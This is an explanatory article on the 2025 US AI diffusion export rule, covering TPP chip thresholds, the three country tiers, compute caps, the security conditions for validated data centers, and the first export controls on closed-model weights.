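# The 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule and Its Tiers of Country Access to AI Chips and Models

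## How the United States controlled AI chip exports before 2025

The AI diffusion rule was a United States export regulation that divided the world's countries into three groups with different access to advanced AI chips and the most capable closed AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published the rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

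The text nevertheless remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026 in a document that also placed new license requirements on five named countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The diffusion rule grew out of controls that the United States first imposed on China in October 2022 and then widened in several steps.

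### Why chips are a point of control

Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that computing power is by far the easiest of these for a government to control. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, and an official can count them and measure their speed. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, often takes thousands of specialized chips in one data center that uses a great deal of electricity, so the training is hard to hide.

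A handful of firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the making of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. For example, Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the H100, a data center chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. Most stages of the supply chain use US software and tools, even in foreign factories, which gives the US government a legal basis for controlling chips that never pass through the United States.

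Sastry and colleagues also described limits to this approach. Some specialized models could be dangerous despite needing little computing power. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Controls also give buyers a motive to smuggle chips, find workarounds and eventually build their own supply chain. The argument for controlling chips is therefore strongest for the largest training runs, which were BIS's concern in 2025. Leading developers had increased the computing power used for their biggest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and they planned clusters (groups of chips working as one system) many times larger by 2030.

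Such a cluster produces a set of numbers called model weights. A developer first writes the model's architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. The outputs are close to meaningless until an optimization algorithm uses large amounts of data to adjust the weights, which set how much each operation counts. BIS pointed out that architectures are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Training a new set of weights can be far harder, so the weights are the part worth stealing.

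Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model on suitable chips, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copy. A customer who rents computing power from a cloud company can train a model on the company's machines, perhaps in a third country, without possessing a chip. Most people use AI through an app or an application programming interface (API), which sends their requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers. They get neither chips nor weights, and the developer can cut off their access.

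Export law developed around things that cross borders, and it applies unevenly to the ways companies get access to AI chips. Sending a chip to China is plainly an export, but before 2025 a company in China could rent time on the same chip in a data center abroad. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, called this a significant loophole that had troubled BIS officials for several years.

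### How an export control works

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress gave it two aims that can conflict. The first is to restrict exports of goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security. The second is to preserve American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, which Congress treated as a security interest in itself. Banning a chip's sale abroad serves the first aim but may damage the second, because the American company loses revenue and a foreign rival may win the customer.

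BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, each with a code. The code is 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers containing them. For each code, BIS decides which destinations require a license, meaning government permission for the transaction. The requirement also covers reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers to a new user within a foreign country. A license exception lets a seller who meets its conditions ship without applying for a license.

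When a company applies for an export license, officials often start from a default answer. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse, and under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. They may also review applications case by case, with no default.

BIS sorts destinations into lettered country groups. The most important for chip exports is D:5, which contains the roughly two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. BIS treats Macau the same way for chips. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and A:5 and A:6 cover closer partners. Some countries belong to more than one group.

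The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to chips made abroad, including those made in Taiwan, which a license requirement on American goods alone would do little to restrict. BIS applies the rule when two conditions are met. First, the chip must reach the controlled level of performance and be made with specified US software or technology, or in a plant whose essential equipment was. Second, the supplier must know that the chip is bound for a restricted destination. US law then applies to the sale even when the manufacturer, the seller and the buyer are all foreign. Gibson Dunn judged that BIS had arguably extended such rules faster than it could enforce them abroad.

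BIS defines the controlled level of performance mainly by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the values that the chip multiplies. Including it puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since chips can usually do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. For the main version of the H100, NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page from a university computing service, gives the rate without the shortcut as half, or 1,979 trillion. TPP uses the lower rate:

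1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same result, because half the speed is multiplied by twice the bit length. One H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800, and a cluster of 1,000 has about 15.8 million. Under the thresholds in force by January 2025, the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. It also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they packed enough performance into a small enough area. TPP measures only peak arithmetic speed, but how well a cluster trains a model also depends on memory and networking. In December 2024, BIS placed separate controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

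### October 2022: controls on China

The United States restricted some chip sales to China before it published a rule. In late August 2022, BIS notified Nvidia and AMD that certain shipments to China now required a license, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*. Export regulations allow BIS to impose a license requirement on a company simply by notifying it.

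The general rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), followed on 7 October. It required a license to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. The bureau cited military and human rights concerns, saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and to monitor its citizens. Applications to sell the chips faced a presumption of denial. There were a few license exceptions, such as for repairs and software updates to equipment already lawfully in China, and for shipments to US government agencies.

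BIS also tried to limit China's ability to make such chips itself. It restricted manufacturing equipment and the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories, and it required licenses for more foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organizations already on a US blacklist. Gibson Dunn described the controls as a "chokepoint" strategy aimed at chips, chip-design software, and chipmaking machines and their parts, areas where the United States and its allies held a large lead.

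Some of these measures took effect on the day of their release. BIS issued them as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the public is still commenting on it. Companies later complained that they had no time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts. The diffusion rule, by contrast, had a four-month grace period, which gave a new administration time to drop the rule before anyone had to comply.

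The 2022 controls required a license to export certain chips to China but not to most other countries, so a Chinese company could receive them through a subsidiary abroad. The foreign direct product rule did not close this gap because it depended on the supplier knowing that the goods were bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to Macau in January 2023, but exports to most other places still did not need a license.

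### October 2023: more countries, and Chinese companies everywhere

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, extended the license requirement for advanced chips to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in partner group A:5 or A:6. The bureau's stated reason was the risk that buyers in the added countries would pass chips on to China.

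It added a test based on ownership. A seller now needed a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world, including to allied countries, if it knew that the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS had in mind Chinese cloud companies that build data centers abroad and let firms in China train their models there. Sales to such buyers faced a presumption of denial wherever the data center was located.

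Other buyers in the added countries got a presumption of approval. These countries included Gulf states in D:4, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments wanted to build large AI data centers. American suppliers could still sell to them, but the US government now had to approve each buyer and shipment. Buyers could not tell from the presumption how many chips officials would approve in total, and officials had no published policy on how much computing power any one country should have.

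The ownership test stopped a Chinese company from buying H100s for its own data center in, say, Malaysia, but still let it rent H100s that a Malaysian company owned. Gibson Dunn reported that companies in the restricted countries turned increasingly to foreign data centers and cloud services after the 2022 and 2023 controls, partly because assembling a large cluster through subsidiaries and middlemen was hard and costly. Purchases also continued, and in January 2025 BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips.

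### October 2024: approved data centers

Licensing each shipment separately was slow by design, even for trusted buyers. In October 2024 BIS offered data centers an alternative by expanding an existing program for validated end users, which are companies it vets in advance. Suppliers could send controlled chips to an approved data center without a separate license for each shipment, provided the data center met security conditions. Data centers were eligible in any country where the chips required a license, except those in D:5. BIS presented the program as a way to let other countries build up AI while keeping the chips secure.

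The program could attract only companies that needed a license. A local company in Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil, which the 2023 rule had not added to the list of countries requiring one, could buy as many H100s as it could afford without a license, so it had no reason to accept American security conditions in exchange for approval. The license requirements relied on older country groups. Officials had drawn up groups D:1 and D:4 around national security and missile technology, and membership was a poor guide to where someone might assemble enough chips to train a frontier model.

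BIS had based its earlier controls on the view that even a small number of advanced chips could help the armed forces and intelligence services of certain countries. Through 2024 it worked with the Defense, State and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies to assess the effects of very large sales to all other countries. They concluded that chips and models faced some risk of theft or diversion in any foreign country, even an ally with strict export controls of its own. They also concluded that American companies might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and that the world would miss many of AI's benefits if foreign companies could not buy chips in bulk. BIS decided to permit these sales but limit their volume for countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo.

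## January 2025: how the rule divided countries and capped their chips

With the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sought to control the location of the large chip clusters that can train the most advanced AI models, and of the resulting model weights. It wanted companies to build the clusters in countries with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse, and to store the weights abroad only under strict security. It placed no new restrictions on using the models through apps and APIs. BIS also hoped that spreading the largest clusters and newest weights in stages would give officials and developers time to study the risks of each generation of models and prepare safeguards before it reached the rest of the world.

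The government also had commercial aims. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released on 13 January, called for the world's AI to run on "American rails" while frontier training stayed in the United States. Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the infrastructure for frontier training would remain in the United States and closely allied countries.

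### A license requirement for every country

BIS now required a license to send chips in the most tightly controlled category, or computers containing them, to any country, including Canada and the United Kingdom. It also widened the foreign direct product rule so that the requirement covered chips made in Taiwan with US technology, wherever they were going. BIS then used exceptions to exempt much of this trade from the requirement. It argued that a worldwide requirement would let officials see where the chips were and who was using them, and attach conditions even to low-risk sales.

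The requirement did not cover every AI chip. A less powerful category still needed a license only for export to the country groups that BIS had named in 2023. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) noted that chips below the performance threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count against the new national caps. BIS also extended an existing exception to all countries outside the third tier. It covered chips that met the threshold but were not designed or marketed for data centers, such as powerful gaming cards.

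Another exception, meant to protect the supply chain, let private companies outside the third tier receive controlled chips without a license if they were developing, producing or storing them, for example while assembling servers for a customer elsewhere. They could not use those chips to train models, and the suppliers had to record what entered and left each facility. These chips did not count against a country's cap.

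### The three groups of countries

BIS listed 18 partners alongside the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Commentators called this group the first tier. Companies based in these places could generally obtain unlimited chips for use there without a license, once they certified that they would follow certain conditions.

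BIS gave two criteria for the list. A partner's government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology. The country also needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests it shared with the United States. BIS did not explain how each listed country met these criteria or why others failed them.

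The third tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. *US Commerce Dept. Rule Expands Licensing Requirements for AI-Related Materials*, a note by Egan, Sullivan and Stewart of the law firm Skadden, lists 23 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Belarus, Cuba, Iraq, Myanmar and Syria. BIS kept its strict rules for these destinations, with a presumption of denial for data center chips.

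Every other country fell into the second tier, including some of the United States' closest partners. The tier included 17 of the European Union's 27 members: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. It also included 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Türkiye and Iceland, as well as Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen.

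Gibson Dunn put Cyprus in the third tier, apparently by mistake. The State Department had suspended its arms restrictions on Cyprus in October 2023, and BIS's *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024) recorded that Cyprus had left the embargoed group as a result. Cyprus was also absent from that group in the version of BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official table of country groups, in force when the rule appeared.

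The same table shows how far the new list departed from older measures of trust. Its Group A has six columns, most of them for membership of international bodies that coordinate export controls. Poland, Portugal, Greece, Austria, the Czech Republic, Switzerland and Türkiye each appeared in five columns, as did Germany and Japan, yet BIS put those first seven countries in the second tier. It put Taiwan, which appeared in only one column, in the first tier.

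Analysts had to infer why countries were placed in the second tier. Gibson Dunn thought the common factor was a US belief that their governments had not yet adopted American-style controls on AI chips and computing power. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, likewise suggested that there was an unofficial test of how closely a country's reexport controls and enforcement matched those of the United States. It also offered explanations for particular countries and regions, such as India's history of nonalignment, Swiss neutrality, and the fear that goods would leak to China through Southeast Asia or Eastern Europe. These explanations fit the first of BIS's published criteria, but the analysts did not have access to the findings officials relied on.

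The rule partly loosened controls on some second-tier countries. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia had needed a license for any advanced data center chip since 2023, and CSIS expected them to benefit from the new exception for small orders. BIS opened that exception to every country outside the third tier but, probably by oversight, left it off a separate list of the exceptions that sellers could use in groups D:1 and D:4, which include the Gulf states. The rule tightened controls on Poland, Malaysia and Singapore, which had previously faced no limit and now had a cap.

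### Why the owner's nationality mattered

To receive chips freely under the first-tier exception, a company had to be located and headquartered in a first-tier country and have no ultimate parent company based outside those countries. Because Poland was not in the first tier, a Polish company's data center in Germany did not qualify, although a German company's data center there did.

BIS had previously applied its ownership test only to companies from embargoed countries and Macau. Extending the test to the second tier closed a way around the national caps. Otherwise, a company from a second-tier country could have used a subsidiary in Germany to buy chips it could not buy at home.

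The policy for reviewing license applications was less clear when a buyer was located in one tier and headquartered in another. One paragraph set a presumption of approval, with no stated cap, for any buyer located or headquartered in the first tier. The next applied the national cap to shipments into second-tier countries and to buyers headquartered there. A Polish company in Germany and a German company in Poland each fell under both paragraphs.

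First-tier buyers also had to promise not to pass the chips on to companies based outside the first tier without permission, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced closed models. The supplier had to submit this certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips with a total TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s.

### Small orders

A buyer in the second tier could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million in each calendar year without a license. That equals about 1,700 H100s:

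26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700

The limit applied to the ultimate parent company that owned the chips and counted chips from all suppliers together, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and obtain a statement that the buyer had not used up the year's allowance. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment totaling 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

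According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. These chips did not count against any national cap. Each buyer had its own allowance, so a country with many buyers could import many chips this way. Ten unrelated companies using their full allowances from 2025 through 2027 would receive chips totaling 807 million TPP, slightly more than the cap on licensed sales to their whole country.

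### The country allocation

For larger orders, an ordinary company in a second-tier country needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the licensed chips for that country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, over 2025 through 2027. After that, it would apply a policy of denial. Every second-tier country had the same allocation, from India, with about 1.4 billion people, to Malta, with about half a million.

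BIS did not divide the allocation among a country's buyers, so early applicants could have used it up. BIS required a purchase order or firm contract with each application to discourage companies from reserving chips they might never buy. It also generally limited these licenses to one year instead of the usual four. It planned to publish each country's running total online.

In the preamble to the legal text, BIS described the counting method in two conflicting ways. It called the 790 million TPP a "cumulative maximum installed base", which suggests a limit on the total computing power installed in a country through 2027. But it also said it would add up the chips licensed to each destination "in a given calendar year", which suggests a yearly quota. A yearly quota would have allowed a country about 150,000 H100s over the three years instead of 50,000.

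Under the rule's legal text, BIS would keep one cumulative total of the TPP licensed to each country from 2025 onward, with no new allowance each year. The total would exclude chips exported before 2025, so a country that already had 30,000 H100s at the end of 2024 could still have obtained licenses for another 50,000. If it used all of those licenses in 2025, it would have had to wait until after 2027 for more, unless BIS raised the allocation.

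The rule left some smaller questions about counting chips unanswered. According to the preamble, chips would stop counting if they failed or if their owners lost, resold or moved them, but the legal text on country allocations does not repeat this. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a web page of answers to common questions, said that counting began on 1 January 2025. But suppliers could ship to countries such as Malaysia without a license until companies had to comply in May, so a total of licensed chips would seem to miss those shipments.

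A government could as much as double its country's allocation, to 1,580 million TPP or about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. The White House described these as arrangements that would align a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. Officials could decide whether to grant an increase and how large to make it. BIS published an empty list for governments that had given assurances. No country had joined it by 28 July 2025, according to a copy of BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) checked that day.

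### National validated end users

BIS divided its 2024 program for pre-approved data centers into a national and a universal status. A company that wanted a larger cluster could apply to become a national validated end user in one country but needed separate approval for each additional country. Companies from outside the third tier, including American ones, could apply. The owner of the chips had to submit the application, and if another company operated them, that company needed approval too.

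The limit applied to each company in each country and rose over time. BIS stated the limit in total processing performance (TPP), but the figures correspond to round numbers of H100s.

| Period | Limit per company per country (million TPP) | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|
| First quarter 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
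| Fourth quarter 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| First quarter 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| Fourth quarter 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Each figure is the total a company was allowed to have installed at that time, not an extra amount for the quarter. A company with 40,000 H100s in early 2025 could therefore add 20,000 in the second quarter. Chips that failed or left the site stopped counting. These limits were separate from the country allocation, and several approved companies could operate in one country, so the rule put no fixed ceiling on a second-tier country's total computing power.

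BIS chose the figures to keep these clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size that it believed developers would need to train the most advanced models. It referred to an extensive analysis of cluster sizes and their likely growth but did not include it in the rule. If each limit was a year behind the frontier, the schedule suggests that officials expected the largest training clusters to have about 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, the limit for early 2026, and about 320,000 a year later.

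The limit grew eightfold in two years and then stayed flat throughout 2027, so an approved company would have fallen further behind that year if frontier clusters kept growing. BIS said it would review the limits annually and set later ones as conditions changed. It gave the 12-month reasoning only for national validated end users. For the much smaller country allocation, it said only that buyers could develop any model short of the frontier.

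### Security conditions for approved data centers

Validated end users had to meet 19 numbered conditions, several of which concerned ties to third-tier countries. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries could have no links, including joint research, to military or intelligence bodies covered by US export restrictions. They also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment made by companies from third-tier countries. Meeting this condition could be expensive. CSIS noted that many second-tier countries had built Chinese networking equipment into their infrastructure because it was cheaper. The company also had to report most investments in it from third-tier countries, with an exemption for small stakes in companies listed on first-tier stock exchanges.

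The data centers had to meet standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security level for cloud services that handle unclassified federal data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this each year. The server core could not have windows, and the site needed either 24-hour guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Staff with unescorted access had to pass background checks, and anyone who had worked for a third-tier government was ineligible.

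Other conditions protected weights from theft over a network. Companies had to store the weights of the most advanced closed models on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface for tasks such as running the model. BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet the main requirements on site security, AI cybersecurity and staff vetting.

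Validated end users had to report twice a year how many controlled chips they had and where, and had to open their records and facilities to inspection. National validated end users also had to list their customers and explain how they could prove that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested timing signals between a chip and a nearby secure server, since signals take longer to travel if the chip is far away.

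An approved company needed further permission to train the most advanced closed models using chips in second-tier countries, or to rent out computing power for that purpose to a company based outside the first tier. Without that permission, it could still run existing models for customers. It could also fine-tune an advanced model, meaning train it further for a particular use, if this took no more than 25% of the original training computation. Extra chips would therefore have let a company in Brazil serve many more users, but not train a closed frontier model without further permission.

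Some companies needed a government's cooperation to qualify. BIS said in one part of the rule that it might seek assurances from the host government before approving a national validated end user. Under the numbered conditions, a second-tier company was eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and it could lose its status if either government ended the arrangement.

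### Universal validated end users

Companies based in first-tier countries could apply for a broader status called universal validated end user. One approval let a company build data centers anywhere outside the third tier if it met the same security conditions and gave BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. BIS aimed to decide on complete applications within 30 days. Chips sent to these companies did not count against a host country's allocation.

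BIS limited where they could put their computing power, counting everything owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries:

- at most 25% of the total outside the first tier;
- at most 7% in any one country outside the first tier;
- at least 50% in the United States, if the company was American.

Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export regulations for telling companies where to keep their computing power. It compared these location limits with the government's efforts to persuade chipmakers to move production to the United States.

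Suppose an American cloud company owned the equivalent of one million H100s. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the first tier as a whole. It could place up to 250,000 in the second tier, but no more than 70,000 in any one country there. It would need at least four countries to place all 250,000, for example 70,000 each in India, Brazil and Poland and 40,000 in the United Arab Emirates. A French company of the same size would face the same second-tier limits of 25% in total and 7% per country, but would not have to keep half of its chips in France.

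These limits were shares of a company's total, so they favored the largest companies. To put 100,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, a cloud company would need about 1.43 million overall:

100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,430,000

A company with 100,000 chips in total could put only 7,000 in Malaysia. It might be allowed more there as a national validated end user, because that limit did not depend on the company's size.

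The shares were close to existing practice for the industry as a whole. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that more than half of AI data center capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in the first tier. The limits would mainly have constrained companies whose foreign plans were concentrated in one place. CSIS gave the example of Oracle, whose planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have pushed it over the 7% limit.

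### A site with 100,000 chips

Ownership would have mattered a great deal to a second-tier country that wanted one very large data center. Suppose a local company planned to install 100,000 H100s there, with a total TPP of about 1,583 million. Under ordinary licenses, it could obtain only half of them before the country reached its allocation. If the government gave security assurances and BIS doubled the allocation, the company could obtain almost all of them. The site would then take nearly all the licensed chips available to the country through 2027, leaving other buyers with little beyond small orders.

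The same company could have had 40,000 chips in early 2025 and 100,000 by the end of the year as a national validated end user, without any counting against the country's allocation. The government could also have invited a universal validated end user to build the site, but that company would have needed at least 1.43 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

Because BIS capped computing power rather than the number of chips, the limits allow fewer of the newer, more powerful chips. CSIS converted 50,000 H100s into about 21,988 of Nvidia's B200 or 13,193 of its GB300, which implies a TPP of about 36,000 for each B200 and 60,000 for each GB300. At the same rates, the small-order allowance would fall from 1,700 H100s to about 742 B200s or fewer than 450 GB300s.

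| Chip | TPP of 100,000 chips (million) | Approximate number under one country allocation | When one national validated end user could install 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| H100 | 1,583 | 50,000 | End of 2025 |
| B200 | 3,600 | 22,000 | End of 2026 |
| GB300 | 6,000 | 13,200 | Not by the end of 2027 |

CSIS argued that the caps would become more restrictive in practice as hardware improved, citing an Epoch AI estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. A fixed cap allows fewer of the newer chips, but that alone does not make it more restrictive, since 22,000 B200s have the same total TPP as 50,000 H100s and need fewer servers. The cap becomes tighter when developers elsewhere use the better chips to build larger clusters. Limits for national validated end users rose until 2027 to offset some of that growth, whereas the country allocation stayed at 790 million TPP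 for all three years.

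## January 2025: the first export controls on model weights

The diffusion rule also controlled the weights of finished AI models. A foreign government or company that obtained a frontier model's weights would not need a large computing cluster to train its own model. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore created classification 4E091, the first entry for model weights on the US list of controlled goods, and required a license to send such weights to any country. The requirement covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, that were trained with more than a set amount of computation.

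### Measuring a model by its training

The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, which BIS used as a stand-in for capability. It relied on research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the amount of training data and the computing power used. With a fixed architecture, more computing power generally gives a better model. Developers also decide how many operations to use before training begins, so they know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. BIS said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

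The legal text includes a formula for a simple network:

operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

For each piece of data, the network performs about two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Language models learn from tokens, which are short pieces of text. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. A model of that size trained on that much data would reach about a third of the threshold:

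6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

Reaching 10²⁶ would take 16,000 H100s about six months if they ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

BIS chose not to set a lower threshold because companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with 10²⁶ operations, to make activities that threaten US security much easier.

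Fine-tuning and other later training counted toward the total. BIS also tried to keep developers from avoiding the count through distillation, which is training a small model on the answers of a larger one. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the generating model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent on training it. For example, if a company used 10²⁵ operations to train a model mainly on the unpublished answers of a closed model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the smaller model would count as having used more than 2.1 × 10²⁶ and would need a license.

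### Why BIS feared a single leak

BIS described the potential risk from even one diversion as extreme, because a thief could copy the weights without limit. A terrorist organization with the weights of an advanced model could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a biological weapon, but these safeguards are easier to remove for someone who has the weights.

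### Who could receive the weights

The license exception that let first-tier companies buy chips freely also covered weights. Companies based in first-tier countries could receive weights in any first- or second-tier country, but in the second tier they had to store the weights in a facility that met the standards for approved data centers on site security, AI cybersecurity and staff vetting. An American developer could therefore keep a copy of its newest model in a secure data center in India and serve Indian customers from there.

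BIS was inconsistent about whether these standards also applied inside the first tier. The only paragraph of the exception that authorizes the export of weights requires secure storage, but the conditions for validated end users require it only for weights stored outside the first tier.

BIS also gave conflicting descriptions of its policy for reviewing license applications. In the preamble, it first announced a presumption of denial for every application involving these weights. A page later, it described a presumption of approval for first-tier destinations and denial for all others. Lawyers repeated both versions. A legal alert on LexBlog reported a presumption of denial for every application, while ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* described a presumption of approval for first-tier countries and companies headquartered there.

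The regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets a presumption of denial for recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the first tier. It gives no default for other recipients. Where a company was based therefore mattered more than where the weights were sent, as it did for chips. The missing default would have made little difference to most first-tier companies, because they could use the exception instead of getting a license.

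Second-tier companies had no such exception. For chips, BIS had given them an annual allowance and a share of a national cap, but for weights they could only apply for a license, with a presumption of denial. Even a second-tier company that became a validated end user could keep controlled weights in a second-tier country only if a first-tier company owned or operated the facility.

US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. BIS waived the license requirement for permanent employees of first-tier companies, so an Indian engineer at an American AI company could keep working with its weights.

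### Three exclusions

The rule required no license for weights that anyone could download. Published technology generally falls outside US export controls, and *The Open Weight Paradox*, an article on the forum LessWrong, noted that constitutional protection for code as speech would be an obstacle to restricting it. BIS also gave policy reasons for this exemption. It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, believed the best ones were weaker than the best closed models, and valued their use by safety researchers and small companies.

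BIS cited a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency. One part of it, *Geopolitical Considerations*, warned that developers in rival countries could learn from open models and undercut the chip controls. Because the rule exempted publication, a developer could release a controlled model's weights to the whole world without a license, but needed one to give a private copy to a company in Portugal.

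Companies often train an open model further and keep the result private. BIS exempted these models if the extra training stayed within a fixed number of operations or 25% of a reference amount, whichever was higher. The fixed number was 2 × 10²⁵ in the preamble but 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the legal text, which takes precedence. If the best open model had required 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could have added up to 5 × 10²⁵ and still exported its private version without a license.

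The rule excluded closed models that were less capable than the best open model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a stronger one was free to download. As open models improved, the threshold would rise and more closed models would escape the license requirement. To determine whether a model was excluded, developers could rely on guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or they could ask BIS to classify it.

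BIS described this exclusion in the preamble as a comparison of capability, but the legal text based it on the number of operations used in training. Officials would find the most capable open model on a set of widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. The estimate was not supposed to fall when methods improved.

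The two versions could lead to opposite results. Suppose matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A company with better, secret methods might build a model stronger than the open one with 2 × 10²⁶, and the legal text would exempt it. A less efficient company might use 4 × 10²⁶ on a weaker model and still need a license. BIS had observed that developers of closed models used proprietary methods to get more capability from the same computing power.

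### Models trained abroad

BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights because a license requirement for American weights alone would not have covered a frontier model trained in France or the United Arab Emirates. The rule treated a data center as a plant and its chips as major components. If the chips were subject to US export controls, so were the weights of any closed model that was trained on them and exceeded the threshold. US jurisdiction thus extended from American technology to chips made with it in Taiwan, and from those chips to models that no American had worked on.

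For example, a French company that trained such a model on H100s in France could send it to its own secure data center in Brazil under the exception, but would need a license to give the weights to a Brazilian company. A Brazilian company that trained the model in Brazil could keep it, but would need a license to give the weights to another Brazilian company. Further training on uncontrolled chips would not remove the restriction. A model trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction would not be subject to this rule.

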